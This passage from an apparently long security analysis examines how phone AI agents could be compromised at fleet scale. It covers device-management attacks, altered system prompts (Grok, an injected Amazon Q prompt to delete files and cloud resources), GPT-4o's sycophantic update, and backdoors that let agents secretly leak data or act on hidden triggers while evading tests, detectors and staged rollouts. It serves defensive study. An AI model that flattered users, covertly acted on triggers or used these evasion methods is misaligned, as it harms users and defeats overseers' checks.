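Stryker at first reported finding no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on 23 March, saying that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide its activity, though the file could not spread. The wipes still seem to have been genuine Intune commands. CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, described the attack as a misuse of legitimate management software and advised companies to require a second administrator to approve wipes.

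Some of the wiped devices were employees' own phones, enrolled in Intune for work, and their owners lost personal data that had nothing to do with Stryker. An employee quoted in the Irish press said everyone with Outlook on a personal phone had lost what was on it. Employers commonly reserve the right to wipe enrolled phones, according to Forrester's *The Stryker Attack*, so these employees had probably agreed to it. They had in mind a lost phone or a change of job, but their agreement gave the same power to anyone who took over the console. An owner who chooses "Always allow" for a phone agent takes a similar risk.

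Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. Ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks and did not fully resume until the first week of April, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Some patients waiting for personalised implants had their operations postponed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack had a material effect on Stryker's first-quarter earnings, but that the company expected no material effect on its full-year earnings.

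No one has reported a break-in at Microsoft itself. Intune keeps each customer's devices separate, so an administrator's account at Stryker gave the attackers no control over other companies' devices. Someone who took over Intune's own servers might have gained control of every customer's devices.

### Kaseya and its customers' customers

An earlier attack spread much further because many companies used VSA, a remote-management tool made by the American software company Kaseya. Many of Kaseya's customers are managed service providers, which look after the computers of smaller businesses such as shops and dental practices. A provider's VSA server can install software on all its clients' machines.

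On 2 July 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in VSA that Kaseya had not yet patched. They broke into servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves and used them to install REvil, a program that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key (Mishcon de Reya's *Large-scale ransomware attack via managed service providers likely to have significant impact* (2021)). Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses (quoted by the security company Rapid7, 2021).

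About 70 percent of the affected customers were service providers, according to Dark Reading's *Kaseya Releases Security Patch as Companies Continue to Recover*. That would be around 40 firms, each of which passed the attack on to about 35 clients on average. One provider, VelzArt, reportedly had 200 to 300 clients affected. Most of the providers' clients had never dealt with Kaseya.

REvil's operators claimed to have infected more than a million systems, which would average almost 670 computers at each of the 1,500 affected businesses. That is hard to believe because most of those businesses were small, and Virginia Tech, a large university that ran its own VSA server, had only about 600 computers infected.

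As far as is known, the attackers did not get into Kaseya's own cloud servers. Kaseya says it acted within an hour of the first warning (Kaseya (2021)), and it shut those servers down as a precaution. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* records no evidence that any cloud customer was compromised. Kaseya did not begin restoring the service until 11 July, so its cloud customers went without the tool for nine days.

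Running the servers separately did not protect their owners, because all the servers had the same flaw. The same problem could arise with phone agents if several phone brands used one vendor's agent but each ran its own copy of the backend. Breaking into one brand's backend would not automatically give an attacker access to the others, but the attacker could use the same flaw on each of them in turn.

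An attack through a service provider's tool in October 2026 was more like taking over an agent's backend. The attackers had stolen credentials for ConnectWise Cloud Backup, an app that many service providers use to copy their clients' Microsoft 365 data. The clients had already given the app access to their accounts, so the attackers needed no further permission to enter. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that they used a team of AI agents to work quickly. According to Microsoft, the campaign reached more than 2,250 organisations' accounts, making 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute (Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*).

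Most attempts in the wider campaign failed, and the attack was on cloud accounts rather than devices. ConnectWise suspended the service and said it had no evidence that the backup data had been compromised (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*).

### How far the comparison holds

Stryker's devices most resemble a phone agent in how they receive commands. They carried out a genuine command that came from the right server over a trusted connection. Andrew Ginter of the industrial security company Waterfall had worried about such an attack for years. His *80K Stryker Devices Wiped Following Iran-Attributed Attack* describes intruders in a cloud system affecting thousands of devices through the devices' own encrypted connections. A phone agent has the same kind of connection to a vendor with the same kind of central authority.

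The biggest difference between a management console and an agent is that the console offers a fixed set of functions, while the agent can use almost any app as its owner would. Still, a console can do more than the Stryker attack suggests. Forrester points out that attackers who control one can also install apps, run scripts and loosen security settings. In 2020, attackers used one company's console to infect its devices with Cerberus, malware that steals banking details.

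Even so, those attackers had to add malware to get into people's bank accounts. An intruder in an agent's backend could instead open the bank's app on a phone where the owner had already signed in. Agents are therefore better suited to impersonating phone owners than consoles, which are better suited to destroying data.

#### Waiting for the owner

A phone enrolled in Intune carries out a wipe command whether or not anyone is using it. An agent may act only after its owner starts a task, and in that case the intruder reaches the fleet gradually. If owners start tasks at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, the share of phones that the intruder has reached after *t* days is

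1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

If each phone ran one task a day on average, the intruder would reach 12 percent of the phones in three hours and 63 percent in a day. In a fleet of 400,000, that would be about 47,000 phones in three hours, compared with nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker. Owners' usage varies more than the formula assumes, so the intruder would reach heavy users early and never reach some others.

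Waiting for owners to use the agent would give the vendor more time to notice the intrusion, but each hijacked task would look more normal because the owner had just used the agent. An intruder who wanted information rather than money might prefer to wait.

#### The cost of running the model

A wipe command is a short message, whereas an agent needs the model to read a new screenshot at every step. As a rough guide to the cost, Alibaba charges 1.5 yuan per million input tokens (small pieces of text or image) for GUI-Plus and 4.5 yuan per million output tokens. A task with 20 steps, each using 10,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, would cost about 0.31 yuan, or four cents. Running it on 400,000 phones would cost the vendor about 124,000 yuan, or less than $20,000.

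Server capacity would be more of an obstacle to an intruder than cost. A vendor buys enough computing power for the number of owners who normally use the agent at the same time. If that is 2 percent of 400,000 phones, the servers can handle 8,000 at once. If stealing $20 from a phone took two minutes, an intruder would need 50 rounds, or 100 minutes, to steal from every phone, and longer if owners were also using the agent.

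An intruder could avoid much of this delay by sending a fixed series of taps without using the model. That would work best on a fleet of identical phones, like ByteDance's, where the buttons are mostly in the same places. But a pop-up or a different version of the app could make every later tap land on the wrong thing.

#### No administrator on the spot

Stryker had its own IT department, which could call in Microsoft and tell employees to remove Intune from their phones. Consumers have no one to do this for them. An owner who sees an odd message in the sent folder can't tell whether a mistake by the agent, a virus or an attack on the vendor caused it, and doesn't know that thousands of other people have found the same thing. Only the vendor and the companies behind the target apps can see a pattern across many phones. But consumers have no local administrator whose stolen password could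 expose their phones, as one did at Stryker.

If the vendor does notice the intrusion, it can stop agents that use a cloud model by turning off its servers, and owners can go on using their phones by hand. Stryker had no such remedy, because wiped devices stay wiped after the attackers have gone. Kaseya kept its cloud service offline for nine days to protect its customers. A vendor of phone agents could do the same with less disruption to its users, as long as the intruder had not locked it out or already used the agent to install something else.

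## Changing the model or its instructions

An intruder on the vendor's servers loses control when the vendor shuts them out, but a change they made to the model can persist because the vendor's systems keep running the altered version. An outsider may also be able to make some changes without breaking in, by planting malicious examples in the vendor's training data.

A model update can change three things:

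- **The weights.** A model usually has billions of these numbers, and they determine which action it chooses for a given screen and task.
- **The standing instructions**, also called the system prompt. This is text that the vendor puts in front of every user's request, and the owner normally never sees it.
- **The settings.** These are values that the software around the model reads, such as the list of apps the agent may enter or the actions that need the owner's confirmation.

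None of these changes requires changing the installed app, because it carries out the model's reply whichever model or instructions produced it. If the model runs in the cloud, the vendor only has to change a file on its servers. If the model runs on the phone, the phone downloads new weights as data and the same app loads them.

Changing one word in the agent's standing instructions can affect every phone in the fleet. For example, if the instructions say "Ask the user before sending a message", replacing "before" with "after" would make the agent send messages without asking first, unless a check on the phone itself stopped it.

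### What a signature leaves open

A vendor can sign a model file the same way it signs an app. The signature shows who released the model, not how it will behave. This is also true of ordinary software, but an engineer can read the code before signing it and find a line that sends money to a stranger. Engineers can't read a model's weights this way, so they learn how it behaves mostly by trying it on examples, and they can't try every possible screen.

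A vendor may therefore unknowingly sign a tampered model. An attacker who changes the model before the vendor signs it doesn't need to steal the signing key.

Safer file formats don't solve this problem either. Some older model file formats let an attacker hide code that ran when a computer opened the file. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that a newer format, SafeTensors, reduces this danger but doesn't protect against a model that is itself malicious. It also found that few publishers of open models sign them, and that there is no standard way to verify a model across platforms.

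### Two changes to instructions

Standing instructions are the easiest of the three to read and change. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online, someone changed Grok's instructions on X without authorisation on 14 May 2025, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

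Anyone who used Grok on X could have received such an answer. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed and that the problem ended after a few hours. xAI did not explain how the person had got access. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person got around xAI's existing review process for changes to the instructions. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February. It responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's instructions, tightening its reviews and setting up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

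The incident shows that one person can change a model's behaviour for all its users without touching the weights or the app. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a vendor would catch an attack. Users noticed this change because the answers were absurd and appeared everywhere. An instruction that applied only when the owner opened a certain bank's app would affect far fewer tasks and might go unnoticed for much longer.

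On 13 July 2025 a hacker attempted a more destructive attack by putting a malicious prompt into the public source code of Amazon Q, an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor (Johnivan, 2025, *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*). The prompt instructed the assistant to delete the programmer's files and cloud resources, including stored data, virtual servers and user accounts, and presented this as a cleaning job (AWSInsider, 2025, *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*). Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), explained that the attacker had used an access token to make the change, which Amazon's release process then automatically included in version 1.84.0.

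The extension may have had as many as a million users, but the prompt did no damage. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. Security researchers reported the problem on 23 July, ten days after the hacker's change, and Amazon released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Amazon may have known earlier, since AWSInsider dates Amazon's security bulletin to 19 July.

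Amazon technically distributed the prompt in a software update, because the instructions were part of the extension, but the dangerous part was English text addressed to a model. The text reached users in an official Amazon release, so checking who had published the extension would not have revealed a problem. The case is good evidence that an attacker can get instructions into a vendor's release without stealing its signing key. It does not show what the assistant would have done with them, because the error prevented that test. A more careful attacker would probably have found the error by trying the code first.

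### A change to the weights

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all would have used it in the three days before OpenAI began withdrawing the update.

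Users saw no new product, because the update kept the GPT-4o name. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, notes that OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch, all under that name. The model's standing instructions, as well as its weights, may have caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator told his followers he had extracted these instructions before and after the withdrawal and found that they differed. People outside the company had no sure way to separate the two causes.

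The episode is evidence that one vendor's change can reach many users, but not that an attacker could make such a change, because nobody attacked OpenAI. It also shows that a vendor can release a model without knowing how it will behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune that the company's specification for its models has a section on avoiding sycophancy, but the model OpenAI released did not follow that guidance. If a phone agent's model misbehaves without an attack, it may likewise do so in the same way on every phone.

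### Backdoors in screen-operating agents

An attacker who wants to avoid being noticed within days can give the model a backdoor, a hidden rule in its weights that makes it behave normally until a certain trigger appears and then do what the attacker chose.

A phone agent's model can be written as a function *f* that takes a task *T*, a screen *o* and a history of earlier steps *h*, and returns an action *a*. If *f*′ is the model with a backdoor and δ is a trigger on the screen, the attacker wants

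*f*′(*T*, *o*, *h*) = *a* but *f*′(*T*, *o* + δ, *h*) = *a*\*

where *a*\* is the attacker's action. The usual method is to train the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and poisoned ones, in which the trigger is present and the "right" answer is *a*\*. Training then reduces a combined error,

*E* = *E*(ordinary) + α × *E*(poisoned)

If α is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, but if α is too large, the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, which may lead someone to investigate.

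Researchers have planted such backdoors in screen-operating agents and tested them on phone tasks. The backdoor in *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) activated only when the owner made a certain kind of request and the task reached a certain point. The agent then inserted one extra action, such as running a command that leaked private data, and finished the task the owner had asked for.

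*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the stage of training in which a model learns to find buttons on a screen. When a small patch of visual noise was on the screen, the model tapped it instead of the button it was looking for. In one example, an agent told to search eBay for a MacBook tapped "Accept All" on a cookie notice, where the patch was. An attacker could put the patch in a product photo or a profile picture, and it can be too faint for a person to see. The backdoor survived further training on clean examples, which a vendor would do if it built its agent on someone else's model.

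The trigger in the third study was the app icon in a notification. In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to tap when they saw a Discord notification, type when they saw one from WeChat, and report that they had finished when they saw one from TikTok. An attacker could steer the agent by sending a few ordinary messages in the right order, and would need only the victim's contact details. Someone who had planted the same backdoor in a whole fleet of phones could therefore target individual owners later.

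| Study of phone tasks | Trigger | Success when the trigger appeared | Effect on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Type of request plus stage of the task | 99.7% on average | At most 1 percentage point worse on two tests, up to 3 on a harder one |
| Ye and colleagues | Patch of noise, 20 by 20 pixels | 73–91% when they poisoned the part of the model that processes images | Within about 3 points either way |
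| Luo and colleagues | App icon in a notification, three triggers | 90–96% | 0.1 to 3.6 points worse |

These losses are small enough for a vendor to mistake them for normal variation between versions. But a vendor would probably notice another fault in Luo and colleagues' agents. When the researchers planted a larger set of triggers, covering nearly every kind of action, 11 to 25 percent of harmless notifications also set off an action. Most phones receive dozens of notifications a day, so their owners would often see the agent act when it shouldn't.

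The agents in these experiments also differ from commercial phone agents. The researchers used fairly small open models and tested them on recorded screens rather than phones in use. Before Luo and colleagues altered their agents, the best one completed only 12 percent of tasks without a mistake. Cheng and colleagues' agent could run system commands in the background, whereas Gemini's screen automation works mainly through taps, swipes and text. To do the same harm through Gemini, an attacker would have to use those actions, which takes more steps and gives the owner more chances to notice.

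The studies show that someone who controls part of a phone agent's training can plant a backdoor in it with little computing power. Luo and colleagues needed only one graphics processor. Nobody has publicly reported a backdoor in a commercial phone agent's model.

### How little an attacker has to change

An insider may be able to change the model without training it. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. They looked for dormant neurons, small units of the model that have almost no effect on its normal output, and rewrote a few so that each produced the next piece of a command when a trigger appeared.

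Rewriting seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters made it produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8 percent of tests that contained the trigger, and never in tests without it. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 51 percent of the time, or 84 percent when more examples were used to prepare it. The attacker needs write access to the weights file, so inside a vendor this is mainly a threat from employees. An AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, discovered the underlying weakness itself, so the attack takes less expertise than it might seem.

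Terminal agents are easier targets than phone agents in one respect. A short command can download and run a program of any length, which then controls the computer without further output from the model. If a phone agent can only tap and type, an attacker has no equally short way to take over the phone.

Two other studies of language-model agents describe how a backdoor gets past testers. The model in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) misbehaves only if it has a tool for running commands, so someone who tests it in an ordinary chat finds nothing wrong. In *SilentCall* (2026), the agent secretly uses a tool while giving the user the same answer it would have given anyway. A vendor of phone agents would have to test each model in the set-up that owners use, and examine its actions as well as its final reports.

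#### Poisoning the training data

An outsider can't edit a vendor's weights, but may be able to publish web pages that end up in its training data. The best evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that if the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after seeing the phrase.

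With 250 documents, the attack worked on every size of model, but it did not work with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on about 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so that share would have been

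0.001 × 260,000,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, while 155,000 would need a large automated operation that someone might notice.

The result concerns only language models, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Making an agent open a bank's app and pay a stranger is much harder. The phone experiments also needed more poisoned data. Luo and colleagues used about 2,000 poisoned examples per trigger to exceed 90 percent success, and Ye and colleagues poisoned 5 to 10 percent of the data for the stage they attacked. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for the much larger models that leading vendors use.

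For phone agents, there is stronger evidence for a threat from an insider or the supplier of a base model than from an outsider who runs a website.

### Can a vendor find a backdoor?

Vendors can look for backdoors before they release a model. According to the review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger found 36 of 41 poisoned language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The test covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters and backdoors that always produced the same output. Because so few clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

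Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for their own attack. It caught 91.4 percent of the altered models but also flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. If one release in 100 had a backdoor, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. A vendor could probably still investigate every alarm, since it releases models far less often than it receives requests. It could also compare the weights it is about to release with those that came out of training. This would expose an insider who had edited the weights in between, but it would not detect a backdoor that came from poisoned training data.

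Some methods find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" in a particular format. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. These phrases would still help an engineer narrow the search.

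A vendor can also check each action while the agent is working. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for screen-operating agents, tested on recorded Android screens. A normal agent's action depends on its instruction, so the check gives the model a different instruction, such as one to click another button, and measures how much the model's internal state changes. It then blurs parts of the screen one at a time. If the new instruction has little effect, or if blurring something the instruction never mentioned has a large effect, the check stops the action and refers it to a person.

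The check caught 97 percent of the steps on which a backdoor took effect, averaged over five kinds of attack, with a target of one false alarm per 100 normal steps. It added about 10 percent to the time per step. Most of the tests used one model with 3 billion parameters, and the figure fell to 88 percent on a larger model that the researchers had kept back for a final test. Even one false alarm per 100 steps is a lot for a phone agent. If the alarms were independent, a 20-step task would have a

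1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

chance of an unnecessary interruption. The check also covers only triggers that appear on the screen, so it could miss a date or location that reaches the model as text.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Luo and colleagues' attack still succeeded 86 percent of the time after further training on clean examples. Cheng and colleagues had more success by making the agent reflect on its actions, which cut how often it took the attacker's exact action from 100 to 22 percent. But the agent still chose the attacker's type of action 87.5 percent of the time, so it often made a different mistake instead.

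All of these defences depend on the vendor, since most need the model's weights, which phone owners don't have. They could protect owners from a poisoned base model or a backdoor planted by a lone employee, but a vendor that planted the backdoor itself could leave the defences out.

### Why a staged rollout can miss a backdoor

Many software companies send an update to a small share of devices first and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is the clearest argument for such a staged rollout. CrowdStrike's security program for Windows regularly receives content updates, which are data describing new attacks. The installed program reads this data much as a phone agent reads its settings.

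The Hacker News (2024) reported that one of these updates did not match what the program expected, and that CrowdStrike's validation missed the error. The machines that loaded it crashed and kept restarting. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*), but many of them were at hospitals and airlines. The update affected around 1,800 machines for every second it was available, compared with about seven a second in the Stryker attack. Withdrawing it did not repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) records that about 99 percent were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

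The failure shows how much harm a vendor's data file can do before anyone can react, though it was an accident and doesn't show that an attacker could have got into CrowdStrike's update system. CrowdStrike has since added more stages to its releases, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). If it had sent the faulty file to a few thousand machines first, it would have seen them crash within minutes.

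The chance that a first stage of *n* phones reveals a fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the probability that the fault shows itself on any one phone during that stage. Suppose a vendor starts with 1 percent of a fleet of 400,000, or 4,000 phones. A fault that appears on one phone in 1,000 has a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once. The vendor still has to notice it, which is easy with a crash but harder with an agent that sends one odd message.

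With a backdoor, the attacker can choose *p*. If the trigger is a date three months away, *p* is zero throughout the rollout, so making the first stage larger doesn't help the vendor detect the backdoor. Researchers have built language models that become harmful when the current year appears in their standing instructions, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that such models can pass standard safety evaluations. A phone agent often needs to know the date, so the vendor can't easily withhold it.

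Triggers can also depend on where or who the user is. The experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used language-model agents with triggers such as a user location of Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, or a request in French. Vendors often try an update in one country first, which would not reveal a backdoor meant for another. If the trigger is a message from the attacker, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can wait until the rollout is over to send it.

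A vendor can make its tests harder to evade by setting the clock forward on test phones or giving them different locations and languages. This would catch a simple date trigger if the testers happened to try the right date. It is much less likely to catch a trigger like Cheng and colleagues', which needs a certain request at a certain point in a task, because there are far too many combinations to test.

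A date trigger takes effect across the whole fleet at once, so the vendor can't learn from a small first group of phones. The vendor can restore an earlier model on its servers within minutes if it knows which version was clean. If the backdoor has been there for several updates, the previous version may contain it too.

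## Stolen signing keys and hijacked software updates

A malicious software update gives an attacker more lasting control than a change to the backend or the model, because the program it installs stays on the phone. If that program receives commands from the attacker's server, the vendor can't stop it by turning off its own servers.

An attacker needs a signature that phones will accept and a way to deliver the malicious update. In past attacks, some intruders corrupted a company's software before the company signed it. Others took over a server that delivered updates, or used signing keys that had leaked.

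### How Android checks an update

Every Android app must be signed, but Android doesn't check who the signer is. A certificate is a file that contains the signer's public number and usually a name. According to the Android Open Source Project's documentation, developers can create their own certificates without a central authority's approval. A stranger can therefore sign a new app and call it "Gemini".

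The phone would refuse to install that app over the real Gemini, because neither the real app's signer nor a designated successor signed it. The designation is itself a signature. In the method that Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3* sets out, each old key signs the certificate of the next one, which produces a chain such as

*K*₀ → *K*₁ → *K*₂

Suppose a phone has a version of the agent signed with *K*₀ and receives one signed with *K*₂. The phone already has the public key for *K*₀, so without contacting a server it can check that *K*₀ signed the certificate for *K*₁, and then that *K*₁ signed the one for *K*₂.

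Someone who steals *K*₀ could also extend the chain by signing an update that names a new key, *A*, as the successor. Phones that installed this update would reject the vendor's own updates, because the vendor doesn't have *A*. The vendor could not repair the agent on those phones until someone removed the thief's update.

### What each key authorises

An app signing key authorises updates to every app that uses it. Apps with the same key can also share data and grant each other permissions that other apps can't get. If a vendor signed its phone agent and a little-used weather app with the same key, the agent would be at risk if the weather app's developers leaked the key.

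A phone maker's platform key is much more powerful. The maker uses it to sign the core "android" app, which has system permissions, including access to the user's data. Any other app signed with this key can ask to run under the same user ID and get the same access, according to Google's explanation, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*. Preinstalled apps signed with the platform key can use the special permissions that key grants without notifying the owner, according to *FirmwareDroid* (2021).

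Two sources disagree on whether a platform key can also authorise operating system updates. Chainguard's *Principles for secure software distribution* describes platform keys as the ones makers use to ship device updates. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) says that over-the-air updates, which phones download from the maker, use different certificates. Rapid7's account fits Google's definition of the platform key better. If it is right, someone who stole the platform key could make an app with system-level access but couldn't send it out as a system update.

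Google usually holds the app signing key for apps on Google Play. The developer signs each new version with a separate upload key. Google uses that signature to verify the developer's identity, then replaces it with one made with the app signing key. Google's *Use Play App Signing* says Google can reset a lost or possibly stolen upload key. Before Google offered this service, a developer whose key was lost or stolen could only publish a new app and ask every user to install it (Google, 2017).

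Someone who obtained both the upload key and access to the developer's Play account might still get Google to sign a fake update. Storing signing keys with Google also puts the keys for many companies' apps on one company's servers.

Google doesn't hold the signing keys for every app. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google Play's safeguards don't apply uniformly to apps from regional stores, phones without Google's services, or preinstalled apps that aren't listed in the Play Store. ByteDance's agent comes preinstalled on phones sold in China, so ByteDance or ZTE probably holds its keys.

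### Why a stolen key is usually not enough

Phones will accept a fake update with a valid signature, but the attacker still has to deliver it. Someone who has stolen only an app signing key has to persuade people to install a file from outside the usual store, a practice called sideloading. Each additional phone then takes significant effort, because its owner has to be tricked too. If the attacker also controls the channel that normally delivers updates, each additional phone takes almost no effort.

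| Key | What a thief could sign | What the thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| App signing key | A false update to that app | A way to get the file onto phones |
| Upload key | A file that Google accepts as the developer's | Access to the developer's Play account |
| Platform key | An app with system-level access on that maker's phones | A way to get the app onto phones |
| System-update key | A false version of the operating system | Control of the maker's update servers |

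An attacker gains more power over a phone by replacing its AI agent than by replacing most other apps. A false torch app could turn on the light but would have to ask the owner for permission to do much else. A false version of Gemini or of Doubao's agent would keep the real one's power to operate other apps. If the owner had chosen "Always allow", the false Gemini could probably start operating them without showing a dialogue.

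### Hijacked builds

A build system turns source code into the program that customers install. An intruder who controls the build system can add malicious code before the company signs the program. The company then signs the malicious code with its genuine key and sends it out through its normal update service, so the intruder doesn't have to steal the key or find another way to deliver the code.

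The best-known case is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Investigators at CrowdStrike found that the attackers had installed a program on SolarWinds' build system that replaced one source file with a backdoored version while Orion was being built, then restored the original. An engineer who looked at the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the backdoored software and distributed it between March and June 2020.

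SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers' server, and they chose which victims to pursue. In February 2021 the White House said they had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is

109 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 0.6 percent

of the customers who may have installed the update. The American government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had good reason to leave most of the others alone, since each further break-in made discovery more likely. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the backdoor in December, about nine months after the first affected update.

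The larger number is closer to the size of a fleet-scale compromise as defined here, because it includes organisations that the attacker could have exploited but didn't. It is still too high, because it also includes some whose copies of Orion had no internet connection and could not receive orders. The smaller number shows how few victims an attacker may choose to exploit. If an intruder did the same to a phone agent, nearly every owner could have the malicious version for months without suffering any harm that might reveal it.

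Attackers used similar access to disable computers in Ukraine in 2017. The security company ESET found a backdoor in at least three updates to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their accounts and taxes. The earliest of these updates was from April. The backdoor could collect each company's official registration number, so the attackers could identify whose computer they were in. On 27 June they used M.E.Doc to release NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable by encrypting their disks.

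NotPetya also spread by itself between computers inside company networks. It reached multinational businesses with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military.

M.E.Doc is a less clear-cut example of a hijacked build than SolarWinds. ESET thought the attackers must have had access to the program's source code, but Cisco investigators found that they had also taken over its update server. NotPetya is also a poor guide to the damage an attack on phones might do, because much of its damage came from spreading between computers on the same network. An attacker who compromised a phone agent's vendor could reach the phones running that vendor's agent without this ability to spread, but couldn't count on reaching any others.

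Android devices have had the same problem. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Kaspersky had found a backdoor called Keenadu in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. Firmware is the software that comes with a device, including its operating system. One Alldocube tablet had infected firmware versions dating back to August 2023. The backdoor could collect data and take remote commands, and in several cases it arrived in an over-the-air update.

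All the infected firmware carried valid signatures. The researchers concluded that someone had probably added the backdoor during the build, through a malicious component in the source code. Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* reports that every Alldocube firmware version the researchers checked contained the backdoor, including versions released after the company had acknowledged reports of malware. Installing the latest update would therefore not have removed it.

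Requiring several people to sign each release would not have helped much in these cases, since all of them would probably have signed the same corrupted program without knowing it was corrupted. A vendor could also sign a tampered model without knowing it.

### Gigaset's update server

An outside supplier handled updates for the German phone maker Gigaset's older Android phones. In 2021 someone broke into one of the supplier's servers and used it to install malware on customers' phones. The Hacker News reports that the infections began on 27 March and that the supplier prevented further ones on 7 April, after Gigaset alerted it.

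The malware came through a preinstalled system-update app, without the owner downloading anything. It drained batteries and kept opening gambling sites and pages full of ads. According to The Record's *Gigaset smartphones infected with malware due to compromised update server* (2021), owners also reported that their phones sent spam by text message and WhatsApp, and that some lost control of their Facebook accounts. Many owners deleted the unwanted apps, but the apps later reappeared.

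Gigaset said the malware had infected only some phones of the affected models, and that the owners of those phones had not installed earlier updates. Several owners disputed this. BornCity's *Malware infection of Gigaset Android devices* (2021) also quotes a reader who used a remote-management tool on about 110 Gigaset phones. He had blocked sideloading, the Play Store and every other way to install an unapproved app, but the tool had not blocked the firmware's updater. An employer that blocks unapproved apps on its staff's phones could likewise fail to block a preinstalled agent's updater.

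BornCity asked how a third party could put packages on the server unnoticed, and whether the packages were unsigned or someone had lost a signing key. Neither company answered publicly. The attacker may not have needed a stolen key, though. The malware arrived as new apps with names such as "Gem" and "Smart", and Android compares an app's key with an earlier one only when the app replaces something already on the phone. The attacker could therefore have signed the new apps with a newly created key. Only a further check in the updater, such as a list of approved signers, would have stopped the apps.

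A phone agent's vendor would face the same danger if its updater could install additional apps. An intruder on the update server could not replace the agent without the agent's signing key, but could install a second app. That app would have to get its own permissions, so it would be less powerful than a fake version of the agent.

Gigaset also used the internet connection to clean the phones. It told owners to keep them online and plugged in, and said the malware should disappear within eight hours. BornCity reported that some owners still had browser redirects afterwards. The number of infected phones is unknown.

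### Leaked platform keys

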